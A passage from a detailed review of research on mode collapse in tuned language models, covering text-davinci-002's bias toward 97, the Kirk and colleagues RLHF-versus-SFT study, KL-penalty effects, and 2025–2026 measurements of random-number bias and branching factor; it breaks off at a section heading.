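The reply was that OpenAI had never explicitly stated that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model from the paper. Readers could easily think it was unless they read the documentation very carefully. The company did little to correct them, though individual researchers did correct them.

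The two sides agreed on the effect but disagreed about whether to call it a lie. The charge of lying in the strict sense is hard to sustain, because OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the deployed models were trained differently, and attached that footnote to the sentence most likely to mislead readers. But "slightly different" is a poor description of a method with no reward model and no reinforcement learning, especially in an announcement where OpenAI called reinforcement learning the core technique. According to janus, OpenAI did not clarify further until November, while outside researchers drew conclusions about RLHF from a model that had not been trained with it. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the confusion.

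### The retest

Since text-davinci-003 was an actual RLHF model, anyone with API access could now repeat janus's tests on one. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, from Conjecture in March 2023, repeated the random-number tests. On janus's first prompt, which asks for an integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-003 did not show text-davinci-002's strong bias toward 97.

The author then compared the entropy of the base model, the FeedME model and the RLHF model on four prompts. Two came from janus's post. The other two were new and imitated computer sessions about to print a random integer, one in Python and one at a command line. No model consistently had the highest or lowest entropy, so the base model was not reliably more varied than the tuned ones.

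For text-davinci-002, the retest reproduced janus's result: the author agreed that this model collapsed on the two original prompts. The mixed results came from the two added prompts. Janus would have expected little collapse on prompts of that kind, having already reported that text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat distribution when imitating a Python interpreter. The author had chosen them because they look nothing like the questions and instructions in tuning data, and early attempts to rewrite them as questions and answers did not produce collapse either. The results fit janus's remark that collapse depends heavily on the format of the prompt. The new finding was that an RLHF model could lack the bias even on the prompt that had made the bias famous.

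The entropies were uncertain because the API did not return a probability for every token. The author drew bars showing the highest entropy each model could have if the probability outside the integers were spread evenly over all other tokens. These bars can be wide, since a missing 10% of the probability adds 0.3 bits of entropy if it is all on one token and 1.9 bits if it is spread evenly over 50,000.

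The first version of the post had also used davinci as the base model. After commenters pointed out that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002, the author repeated the comparison and found little change, except that the striking case disappeared in which the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The revised post does, however, include such a case, with a prompt that asks for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100. But text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with a number in the range, so its entropy there is not evidence of how it chooses numbers. Another user had a similar problem with a prompt about rolling a die. text-davinci-002 put more than 73% of its probability on 6, while text-davinci-003 put almost none on any number from 1 to 6 and was more likely to fill the space with an X or a blank.

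#### The lawyer's story from a base model

In the retest, davinci was given the opening of the story about LaMDA's lawyer, a comparison that janus had left out. The opening ran up to the lawyer's remark that machines are not people and have no rights, and it did not mention leaving. In six of ten continuations, the lawyer left within five lines. Three got stuck repeating the same few sentences, and in the other, neither happened.

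The opening evidently makes the ending likely even for a model with no tuning, so the story is much weaker evidence for janus's third claim than it first seemed. The untuned model's repeated ending is also evidence against janus's statement that base models had shown no attractors even at low temperature, if an ending that keeps recurring without any editing of the text is an attractor.

It is hard to tell how much weaker the evidence becomes. The author sampled at temperature 0.3. If "I leave" is twice as probable as the only alternative at temperature 1, it is ten times as probable at 0.3, so a base model that tells varied stories in normal use could easily look repetitive at that setting. There were also only ten samples. Six ended in departure, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The post gives no matching count for text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003, and davinci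 was not the base model of either, so it doesn't show whether tuning made the ending more common.

#### Would the KL penalty prevent collapse?

The author suggested that RLHF might preserve variety better than supervised fine-tuning because its KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to its reference. Two distributions with a small enough KL divergence must have similar entropies. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. The author conceded that the mathematical bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

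A simple case suggests that the KL penalty is often too small to prevent a loss of diversity. If the reference model chooses evenly among the 101 integers, the KL divergence of any other distribution from it equals the entropy lost. Moving half of the probability onto 97 lowers the entropy by 2.34 bits, or 1.62 nats, the unit the training objective uses. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the study by Kirk and colleagues, the penalty is 0.08, so the shift improves the objective if it raises the reward by more than that.

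Another difficulty is that the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, whereas the post says it is the base model. If fine-tuning has already narrowed the model, the penalty keeps it close to that narrowed version.

The author also inferred that samples from RLHF models had probably not caused the collapse in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 showed no collapse. However, text-davinci-003 came later, so its samples cannot have been in the older model's tuning data, and OpenAI's earlier RLHF models may have behaved differently. It is also unclear where the training of text-davinci-003 began. If it began with text-davinci-002, then reinforcement learning removed an existing preference for 97 rather than merely not creating one. OpenAI had cautioned in the index that even models with the same training method might have learned from different data, so a difference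 between these two may not come from the method.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern replied that the phenomenon was obvious to anyone who used the models, whatever the entropy plots looked like. In Gwern's experience, davinci gave the most varied output, text-davinci-002 less, and text-davinci-003 the least. Gwern spent a few hours generating waka, a form of Japanese verse that does not rhyme. text-davinci-002 changed topics and even poetic forms easily, while text-davinci-003 produced no usable poems and wrote like a greeting card. Gwern also complained that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming poetry when explicitly asked for something else.

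Scale, the company that supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, had noticed the same change and considered it an improvement. When its testers asked for a rhyming poem, text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme and text-davinci-003 succeeded. The newer model had gained both the ability to rhyme and a habit of doing so. This complicates Gwern's comparison a little, because a model that cannot rhyme reliably will easily write unrhymed poems, but it doesn't explain why the poems also became alike in tone.

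Gwern's main point was that the retest measured the entropy of the next token, which could be normal even in stories that always reach a wedding party. Gwern compared this to a grandmaster who, against a weak opponent, may have several equally good moves at every turn and will win with any of them.

For example, a story of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit per token has 1,000 bits in total, and a choice among sixteen equally likely endings accounts for only 4 of them. If tuning reduced the sixteen endings to one and changed nothing else, total entropy would fall by 0.4%. That is far too little to see on a graph, but a reader would notice the repeated ending after a few stories. Measuring the entropy of the whole text doesn't solve this problem, because wording contributes far more entropy than plot does. Gwern therefore proposed comparing finished texts by the distance between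 their embeddings.

The author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model, but gave up because it put large distances between plainly similar completions. The author also denied having meant that janus's results were wrong, and agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure. But the author did not accept that reinforcement learning needs special measures to prevent collapse, and cited an Anthropic paper that mentions in passing that the KL penalty might not matter at all. If that is right, the post's reason for expecting RLHF to preserve variety no longer holds.

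Given Gwern's objection, the retest supports conclusions only about what it measured. A random integer is a one-token answer, so next-token entropy is the right measure for it, and the retest's finding of no preference for 97 still holds. For poems and stories, the retest included ten samples from a base model but reported none from text-davinci-003. Gwern's evidence on poems is an experienced user's impression, without counts or published samples.

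More tests on OpenAI's models would not have settled the question, as a commenter under janus's correction had explained some months earlier. Nobody outside the company knew what data these models were trained on or which models had generated it, so settling the question would require training new models by different methods on known data. By the time of the retest, even the imperfect comparison was becoming harder to make because OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from the API.

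## The first controlled comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues trained one model with RLHF and a comparable model without it, on known data. They published the final version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their hypothesis that RLHF pushes a model towards one style of text whatever the prompt came from janus's post, and they believed they were the first to demonstrate it rigorously. That demonstration is weaker than their other main result, which concerns repeated answers to a single prompt.

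### Earlier measurements with self-BLEU

Researchers had already measured how reinforcement learning affects the variety of a model's outputs, but in narrower settings. They used self-BLEU, which is adapted from BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Self-BLEU compares each of a model's outputs with the others in the same way, so a high score means the outputs are alike.

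*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with simple rewards for text that contained a given word or satisfied a classifier. One run used PPO with a KL penalty and a classifier for very positive text. Of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were copies of a single text that began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Another text accounted for 3,560 more. This resembles the wedding party anecdote, in which the reward also favoured positive text, but that anecdote did not include counts.

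In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher to write questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. The reward came from a classifier that judged the replies. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, the trained model's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the untuned model's. However, 78% of the trained model's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

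Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences or compared answers across many different prompts. They showed that reinforcement learning can make a language model repeat itself, but not how much ordinary RLHF does so.

### Training the two models

Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, using data from OpenAI's earlier summarization project. The data included about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. The main text gives about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, while an appendix lists 92,858 in the training set.

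The team trained the SFT model for one pass over the written summaries. Ouyang and colleagues had made 16 passes over their own examples and overfitted, so this SFT model was less likely to produce narrow output because of memorisation. The RLHF model started as a copy of the SFT model, and the team trained it with PPO against a reward model, using a KL coefficient of 0.05. They stopped early because the training had converged after about 250 steps. To save computation, they updated only the last fifth of the network's layers in every model.

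The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and kept the SFT run with the lowest loss and the RLHF run with the highest reward. This is normal practice, but it probably favours an RLHF run that has concentrated on high-scoring summaries. The RLHF model also received more training in total. The study did not include a third model that continued with SFT for a comparable time, so it could not show whether extra training of any kind narrows the output.

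Even so, this was a much cleaner comparison than was possible with OpenAI's models. Both models came from the same base model and used the same posts, and the study documents all the training that separates them. The team then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

### Best-of-16 as a control

RLHF could reduce variety because the reward model prefers one kind of summary, or because reinforcement learning narrows the model's outputs far more than the reward scores require. The comparison includes best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, to distinguish these two causes.

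However, the control applies much weaker optimization pressure than RLHF. Choosing the best of 16 samples can make a given summary at most 16 times as likely, because it has only 16 chances to appear. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF with a coefficient of 0.05, a reward difference of 0.14 multiplies the odds between two summaries by 16, and larger differences multiply them by far more. A reward model that causes no visible loss of diversity under best-of-16 might therefore still cause one when a model trains on its scores for long enough.

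The study also reports best-of-16 only for summaries of different posts. The control therefore does not cover multiple summaries of the same post, where RLHF had by far the larger effect. Sixteen best-of-16 summaries of each of 500 posts would have required 128,000 samples.

### Repeated summaries of the same post

RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the two measures that showed a difference. The LLaMA results appear only as charts, so the values here are approximate. EAD, a score based on distinct n-grams (runs of words), fell from about 0.8 for SFT to about 0.4 for RLHF. For texts this short, EAD is close to the proportion of n-grams that are distinct, so sixteen SFT summaries contained about as many distinct n-grams as thirteen summaries with nothing in common, and sixteen RLHF summaries about as many as six. Embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from a little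 over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The third measure, NLI, showed no meaningful difference, with the LLaMA scores all within about 0.003 of each other. NLI measures whether summaries imply or contradict one another. SFT summaries of the same post should seldom contradict one another, so there may have been little logical variety for RLHF to remove.

The team repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of Meta base models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on three different halves of the Reddit data and averaged the results. In the table, the first two columns of scores compare multiple summaries of the same post, and the last compares summaries of different posts.

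| OPT model | EAD, same post: SFT / RLHF | Embedding distance, same post: SFT / RLHF | Embedding distance, different posts: SFT / RLHF / best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.72 |
| 350M | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.15 | 0.73 / 0.68 / 0.71 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.71 |
| 6.7B | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.71 |

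The OPT models lost far more variety than LLaMA did. Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 0.06, one sixteenth of the maximum, so the largest OPT model was writing almost the same summary every time. Its embedding distance was also low, at 0.06. The OPT models' NLI scores fell sharply too, but the paper's main text says that NLI showed no meaningful difference and does not mention this drop. Kirk and colleagues do not explain why OPT at 6.7 billion parameters lost so much more variety than LLaMA at 7 billion.

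Another appendix reports that with most layers frozen, as in the main experiments, the reward models built on the three smallest OPT models agreed with human choices 48%, 50% and 54% of the time, little or no better than chance. LLaMA's reward model agreed 76% of the time. If the small OPT models were trained against those reward models, as the set-up implies, they lost most of their diversity while being optimized for scores almost unrelated to human preference. Even a useless reward model gives some summaries higher scores than others, and reinforcement learning can concentrate on those. A preference for conventional text among human raters is unlikely to have caused this collapse, though it may contribute to collapse elsewhere.

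Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same loss in newer models. They trained two sizes of Google's Gemma and two of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the same Reddit task and drew ten summaries per post at temperature 1. RLHF lowered EAD in all four models, from 0.82–0.84 to 0.66–0.74, and embedding distance from 0.44–0.46 to 0.24–0.33. EAD fell less than Kirk and colleagues found, while embedding distance fell about as much as it did for LLaMA. In the one model whose training they plotted, word variety fell early and then stayed low, so overlong training did not cause the loss.

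Some of the lost variety was evidently avoidable. Sun and colleagues added a bonus for choosing tokens that led to text that was hard for the model to predict. This recovered 13% to 55% of the lost EAD on the Reddit task, depending on the model, without reducing reward. Kirk and colleagues had been unsure whether the tradeoff between quality and variety was fundamental or a defect of current methods, and suspected it was some of both.

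### Summaries of different posts

janus's more alarming suggestion was that a collapsed model takes different prompts to the same place, which across-input diversity can test. For LLaMA, RLHF scored slightly below SFT on EAD and embedding distance, with differences of only about 0.02. Best-of-16 scored about the same as SFT or higher. It did so despite a handicap, because the team drew its candidates at temperature 0.7, having found that this gave better summaries, and a lower temperature normally reduces variety.

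Kirk and colleagues concluded from this that the reward model alone could not explain the drop. In this experiment, best-of-16 summaries also beat the human-written reference summaries more often than RLHF's did, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF's lower diversity therefore brought no gain in quality over picking the best of sixteen samples, though best-of-16 requires sixteen times as much sampling for every answer.

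The OPT results make the across-input finding look fragile. RLHF had a clearly lower embedding distance than SFT at three of the five sizes, but the gap was small at 350 million parameters and disappeared at 6.7 billion. At 6.7 billion, best-of-N (apparently the best of 64 samples for OPT) was the least varied of the three. The appendix nonetheless describes RLHF as consistently less diverse by embedding distance. EAD differed by at most 0.01 between RLHF and SFT at every size above the smallest.

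The largest OPT model thus gives nearly the same answer each time it receives a given prompt, but its answers differ from prompt to prompt. Only the smallest OPT model, whose reward model was useless, behaves much like the wedding party model.

Summarization is a poor task for detecting whether a model keeps returning to one subject, such as wedding parties. A summary of a post about a broken fridge has to mention the fridge, so summaries of different posts will differ in meaning. A small drop in diversity on this task could go with a larger one in fiction, where a model has more freedom to choose its subject. The drop could also reflect only a shared style, such as always opening with the poster's age and problem, and the scores do not distinguish between these possibilities.

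### The missing result on instructions

janus had found text-davinci-002 most repetitive when it answered questions and instructions. Kirk and colleagues also studied models for that task, which another research group had trained with SFT and RLHF. RLHF followed instructions better, and its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar requests with several steps. But initial experiments found no meaningful difference in diversity, and the paper gives no figures for them.

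The team suspected that the null result was due to the measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, while answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and most measures of variety change with length. These are good reasons to doubt that the null result shows equal variety, and not to assume without further evidence that the summarization result applies to chatbots.

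Sun and colleagues trained the same four models to follow instructions, and in every case RLHF had lower EAD and lower embedding distance than SFT. For the larger Gemma model, the older "distinct" score was higher with RLHF than with SFT (0.23 versus 0.21), while EAD was lower (0.74 versus 0.76). When the difference in word variety is small, the result can therefore depend on the measure. Embedding distance was about 0.08 to 0.13 lower with RLHF in all four models, so a real loss of diversity on instructions is likely, at least in models of this size.

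### Why did a stronger KL penalty make things worse?

The KL penalty is meant to keep the RLHF model close to the SFT model, whose outputs were much more varied in this study. Kirk and colleagues therefore expected that raising the penalty's coefficient might increase diversity but reduce quality. They trained LLaMA with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. The higher coefficients generally produced worse summaries, as expected, but also lowered per-input diversity.

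In theory, an RLHF model should be almost as varied as the SFT model it was trained from. At the optimum, with a KL coefficient of 1, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds between two summaries by only 1.6. Training must therefore have ended far from that optimum, and the paper does not explain why.

One possibility, which the study did not test, comes from splitting the penalty into two parts:

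$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for high entropy, and the second for writing text to which the SFT model assigns high probability. Under exact optimization the two terms balance, and the model does best by copying the SFT model. But PPO works from a limited number of samples. If it responded more strongly to the second term, a larger coefficient would drive the model towards the SFT model's most predictable summary of each post.

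In other experiments, the penalty mostly preserved diversity as intended. Perez and colleagues got more varied questions with stronger penalties. At their strongest setting, the questions were about as varied as those of paid human adversaries and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply. Sun and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 for the smaller Gemma model on the Reddit task, and diversity rose while the reward fell. They cite Kirk and colleagues as showing that the penalty strongly affects this balance, but don't mention that a stronger penalty reduced diversity in that study. Both results could be right, since a small increase might raise diversity and a twentyfold increase might lower it, but nobody has tested the whole range on both models.

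Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, also report that a KL penalty made a model's outputs much less similar to one another. However, their method replaces PPO with supervised training on the highest-scoring samples, and it measures the divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the tuned one. This heavily penalizes the tuned model for giving almost no probability to text that the original is likely to produce, so it protects variety more directly than the usual penalty does.

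The theoretical papers also do not explain why a stronger KL penalty would reduce diversity. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) argues that a model can satisfy the RLHF objective with a narrow set of high-reward answers while staying close to the reference model in KL divergence. This explains only why the penalty might fail to preserve diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which analyses models that learn to find paths, concludes that diversity keeps falling without a penalty and that the penalty preserves some of it if the starting model is already capable.

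The closest support for Kirk and colleagues' surprising result comes from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), which found that higher KL coefficients made summaries more neutral in sentiment. But equally neutral summaries can still differ in every other respect. On present evidence, Kirk and colleagues' finding is a good reason to doubt that the KL penalty guarantees variety, but it is too isolated to show that stronger penalties generally cause collapse.

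### Bearing on the six claims

The study strongly supports part of janus's first claim, that repeated answers to one prompt are nearly the same. RLHF made repeated summaries much more alike in two model families, as measured by both wording and meaning, and Sun and colleagues later found a loss of diversity in two more families. "Nearly the same" fairly describes the OPT models but is too strong for LLaMA.

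The claim compared tuned models with base models, though, and this comparison starts from the SFT model, so the scores do not reflect any diversity that SFT had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues later included a base model on the same task and found that SFT also lowered EAD, from 0.95 to 0.90. The missing base model also matters for text-davinci-002 because that model's collapse, whatever its source, came after fine-tuning that included no reinforcement learning of its own.

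The sixth claim, that RLHF is the cause, has moderate support. RLHF can clearly cause a large loss of variety in a model that has already gone through SFT, but it may not be the only cause, and we don't know which part of RLHF is responsible. The best-of-16 control suggests that mild selection by a reward model is harmless, but this evidence covers only the small across-input effect. Some of the variety that RLHF removed may also have been bad summaries, since GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better than the SFT model's.

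The experiment did not test the other four claims. It involved no random numbers or fiction, and nobody edited a summary midway to see whether the model returned to the original ending. The team also compared the two models only at temperature 1, so the scores cannot rule out that RLHF only sharpened the SFT model's probabilities, as lowering the temperature would.

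## Random numbers and token probabilities in later models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions on random numbers, games and poetry. Three of the tuned versions came from an open recipe, Tulu 3, and were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct, made with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which trains a model on the best of several sampled answers.

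### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, though not uniformly. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from equal, was roughly ten or more times as high for the tuned models as for the base models. The SFT model was the least biased of the four tuned models. Every 70-billion-parameter model did worse than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

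The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. Tuning may have exaggerated an existing bias. janus had looked for such an effect in text-davinci-002 and had not found it.

When West and Potts asked the models for ten numbers at once, the counts became more even, and three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models came closer to uniform than the base model. They did so largely by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none.

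The researchers also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could read the model's move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
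| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −22 / −15 | 34 / 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25 / −21 | −18 / 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −35 / −34 | −50 / −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40 / −34 | −55 / −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 / −50 | −13 / −38 |

SFT worsened the models' play only slightly at rock paper scissors but greatly at hide and seek. DPO made them more predictable at both games, and the last stage had less effect. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

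The poetry test measured originality more than variety. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and paid raters compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, most pleasant on none and preferred on one, though four topics is a small sample. The loss of variety is clearer in the poems themselves. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", four of them with "Softly darkness", while the base model's five all begin differently.

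### Less random than the base model, or just a bad random number generator?

In both games, the base models did better than the tuned ones but still fell well short of a random player. A base model can be more random than its tuned version and still be bad at making random choices. Many tests of chatbots' random numbers don't include a base model.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured both in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave models a target distribution, such as a fair coin or a 70–30 choice, and drew 200 answers. They then calculated the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the observed distribution to match the target. For a fair coin, a distance of 0.05 means a 55–45 split.

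| Model family | Average distance over five targets, base | Average distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On the fair coin, tuning increased Llama's distance from an even split from 0.05 to 0.41, a change from about 55–45 to 91–9. The tuned Qwen model gave the same side every time. However, every base model also failed the two harder targets, which had five options with unequal probabilities. The one exception to the general decline was the 70–30 choice, where tuning reduced Llama's distance from the target from 0.15 to 0.02.

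Mistral's makers say they used supervised tuning and no RLHF, so a model can become much less random without it. Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, whose makers published a checkpoint after every training stage. Its distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extra training on data other than instructions did not have a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of further tokens and had a distance of 0.17.

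The researchers could also adjust the effect by adding less or more than the full difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. The distance rose with the amount added, reaching 0.41 for OLMo-2's SFT stage at 125% of the difference.

### Favourites in models tested in 2026

Jang and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city.

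| Model | Request | Favourite | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | Same |
| GPT-4o | Coin flip | Heads (85%) | Same |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (every time) | Gu and colleagues, April 2026, later revised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One of four servers, A to D | C (70%) | Same |
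| GPT-5.5 | A city | Valparaíso, Chile (the vast majority) | Banayeeanzade and colleagues, May 2026 |

When asked for a number from 1 to 100, different models favour different numbers. Text-davinci-002 most often gave 97, while five other tuned families that Jang and colleagues tried most often gave 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Models agree more on small ranges. In Mihalik's undated *Picking a Random Number*, a post about a small personal benchmark, every model's most common answer for a number from 1 to 6 was 4, and every major lab tested had at least one model that only answered 4.

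Some favourites depend on the order of the list rather than the options themselves. When Gu and colleagues offered "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to pick "up", the third option. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models tended to pick "left" and "right", which were then third and fourth. Forbidding a favourite promotes another. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% of calls.

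The prompt given to Gemini 3.1 Pro described a security patrol that must inspect each of four servers with equal probability, so that an attacker cannot guess which one is safe to attack. If the patrol were random, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini almost never inspected servers A or D, so an attacker who had noticed would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. Gemini models also tended to make C the correct answer when they wrote multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports the same kind of bias in answer positions, and finds that synthetic data about people can miss the requested demographic mix for the same reason.

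Written reasoning does not reliably help models choose at random. Mihalik prints a trace in which the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 settles on 4, changes its choice to 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 and 3 in turn, and then answers 4. Models also have difficulty supplying their own randomness. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 16,000 characters of supposedly random text from each of several models, and all of them overused certain characters, such as # and @. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number from outside into a draw from another distribution, so the difficulty is in generating the number. GPT-4o could also write out the probabilities of a target distribution almost perfectly but failed to sample from it.

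*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) rejects the idea that models pick lottery tickets uniformly, but points out that a biased random process is still random. A few dozen draws can also look uneven even when every number is equally likely. In the real lottery the paper uses for comparison, the number 44 did not come up once between June and August 1999.

### Does tuning keep the base model's order?

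Gu and colleagues published probabilities that can test janus's claim that a tuned model's order of preference is unrelated to the base model's. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and read off the probability of each as the first token of the answer, with reasoning turned off. These are the percentages for OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
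| Base | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Tuned | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The base model is as unpredictable as an even choice among 9.6 digits, and the tuned model is as unpredictable as an even choice among 2.7. The two models still rank the digits in largely the same order. The digits 3, 4, 5 and 7 are the four most likely in both rows, and the rank correlation between the rows is 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). Together with the shared preference for 7 in Llama 3.1, this is evidence against janus's claim, at least as a general rule. text-davinci-002 may have been unusual, or its order may have been more closely related to the base model's than it looked in a plot of 101 integers.

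The same figures can be used to test the theory that tuning only lowers the temperature. If it did, the odds between any two digits in the tuned model would be the base model's odds raised to the same power for every pair. The odds between 3 and 9 imply a power of about 7, while those between 3 and 6 imply about 24. No positive power works for 3 and 4, because 4 is slightly more likely than 3 in the base model, but 3 is almost 16 times as likely as 4 in the tuned model. The strict theory is therefore wrong for this model, although sharpening with some reshuffling describes the change quite well.

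West and Potts had reached a similar result with a different method. They sampled each tuned 8-billion-parameter model at several temperatures from 1 to 3 and chose the lowest one at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Under the strict theory, the tuned model's numbers should have been at least as evenly distributed as the base model's, but in every case they were less so. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid numbers.

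Both tests have limitations. The digit probabilities are for one prompt, and a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off is not being used as its makers intended. West and Potts also worded the prompts slightly differently for the base models, since a base model does not follow a bare command, so some of the difference could come from the prompts. Still, wording is unlikely to explain why several tuned versions of one base model, and several other model families, all moved in the same direction.

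### The branching factor

A random digit takes one token, while a story takes hundreds. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are over a whole answer. Their branching factor is the effective number of next tokens the model has to choose from at each step, on average:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

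$H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the total entropy, in nats, of $N$-token answers to the prompt $x$. A model that sampled each token uniformly from three options would have a branching factor of 3 and could produce $3^N$ equally likely answers.

The researchers could not sum the entropy over every possible answer, so they drew 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. For short answers, they computed the exact entropy at each step and averaged it. For long answers, they averaged the negative log-probability of the tokens actually drawn, which required less computation. The expected negative log-probability at each step equals the entropy, and the deviations mostly cancel over a long text. The results are lower bounds because 50 answers miss rare possibilities. Comparisons are meaningful only between models that split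 text into tokens the same way.

Tuned Llama models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models on tasks that included news, stories and exam questions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where tuning lowered the factor from about 12 to about 1.2 in some cases. Over ten tokens, a constant factor of 12 would correspond to about 62 billion possible openings, and a factor of 1.2 to about six. Tuning affected the factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The gap was smaller for OLMo-2. It almost disappeared on science questions at temperature 0.6, where Llama 3 70B had a factor of 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after.

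Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly teaches a model to begin with certain words, such as "Sure", and that the base model can already produce the predictable text that follows. To test this, they generated text with a 70-billion-parameter base model, but took the next word from a small tuned model wherever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped. A model's first few words may therefore account for much of the loss of diversity in the rest of its answer.

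A high branching factor is not good evidence of varied output, although a low one is good evidence of narrow output. Gwern's objection to the 2023 retest applies here too, because a model could end every story at a wedding and still have a high branching factor. The measure also does not distinguish two phrasings of one idea from two different ideas. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this second limit, and they found no consistent relation between the branching factor and the variety of words in samples.

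#### What the interventions say about attractors

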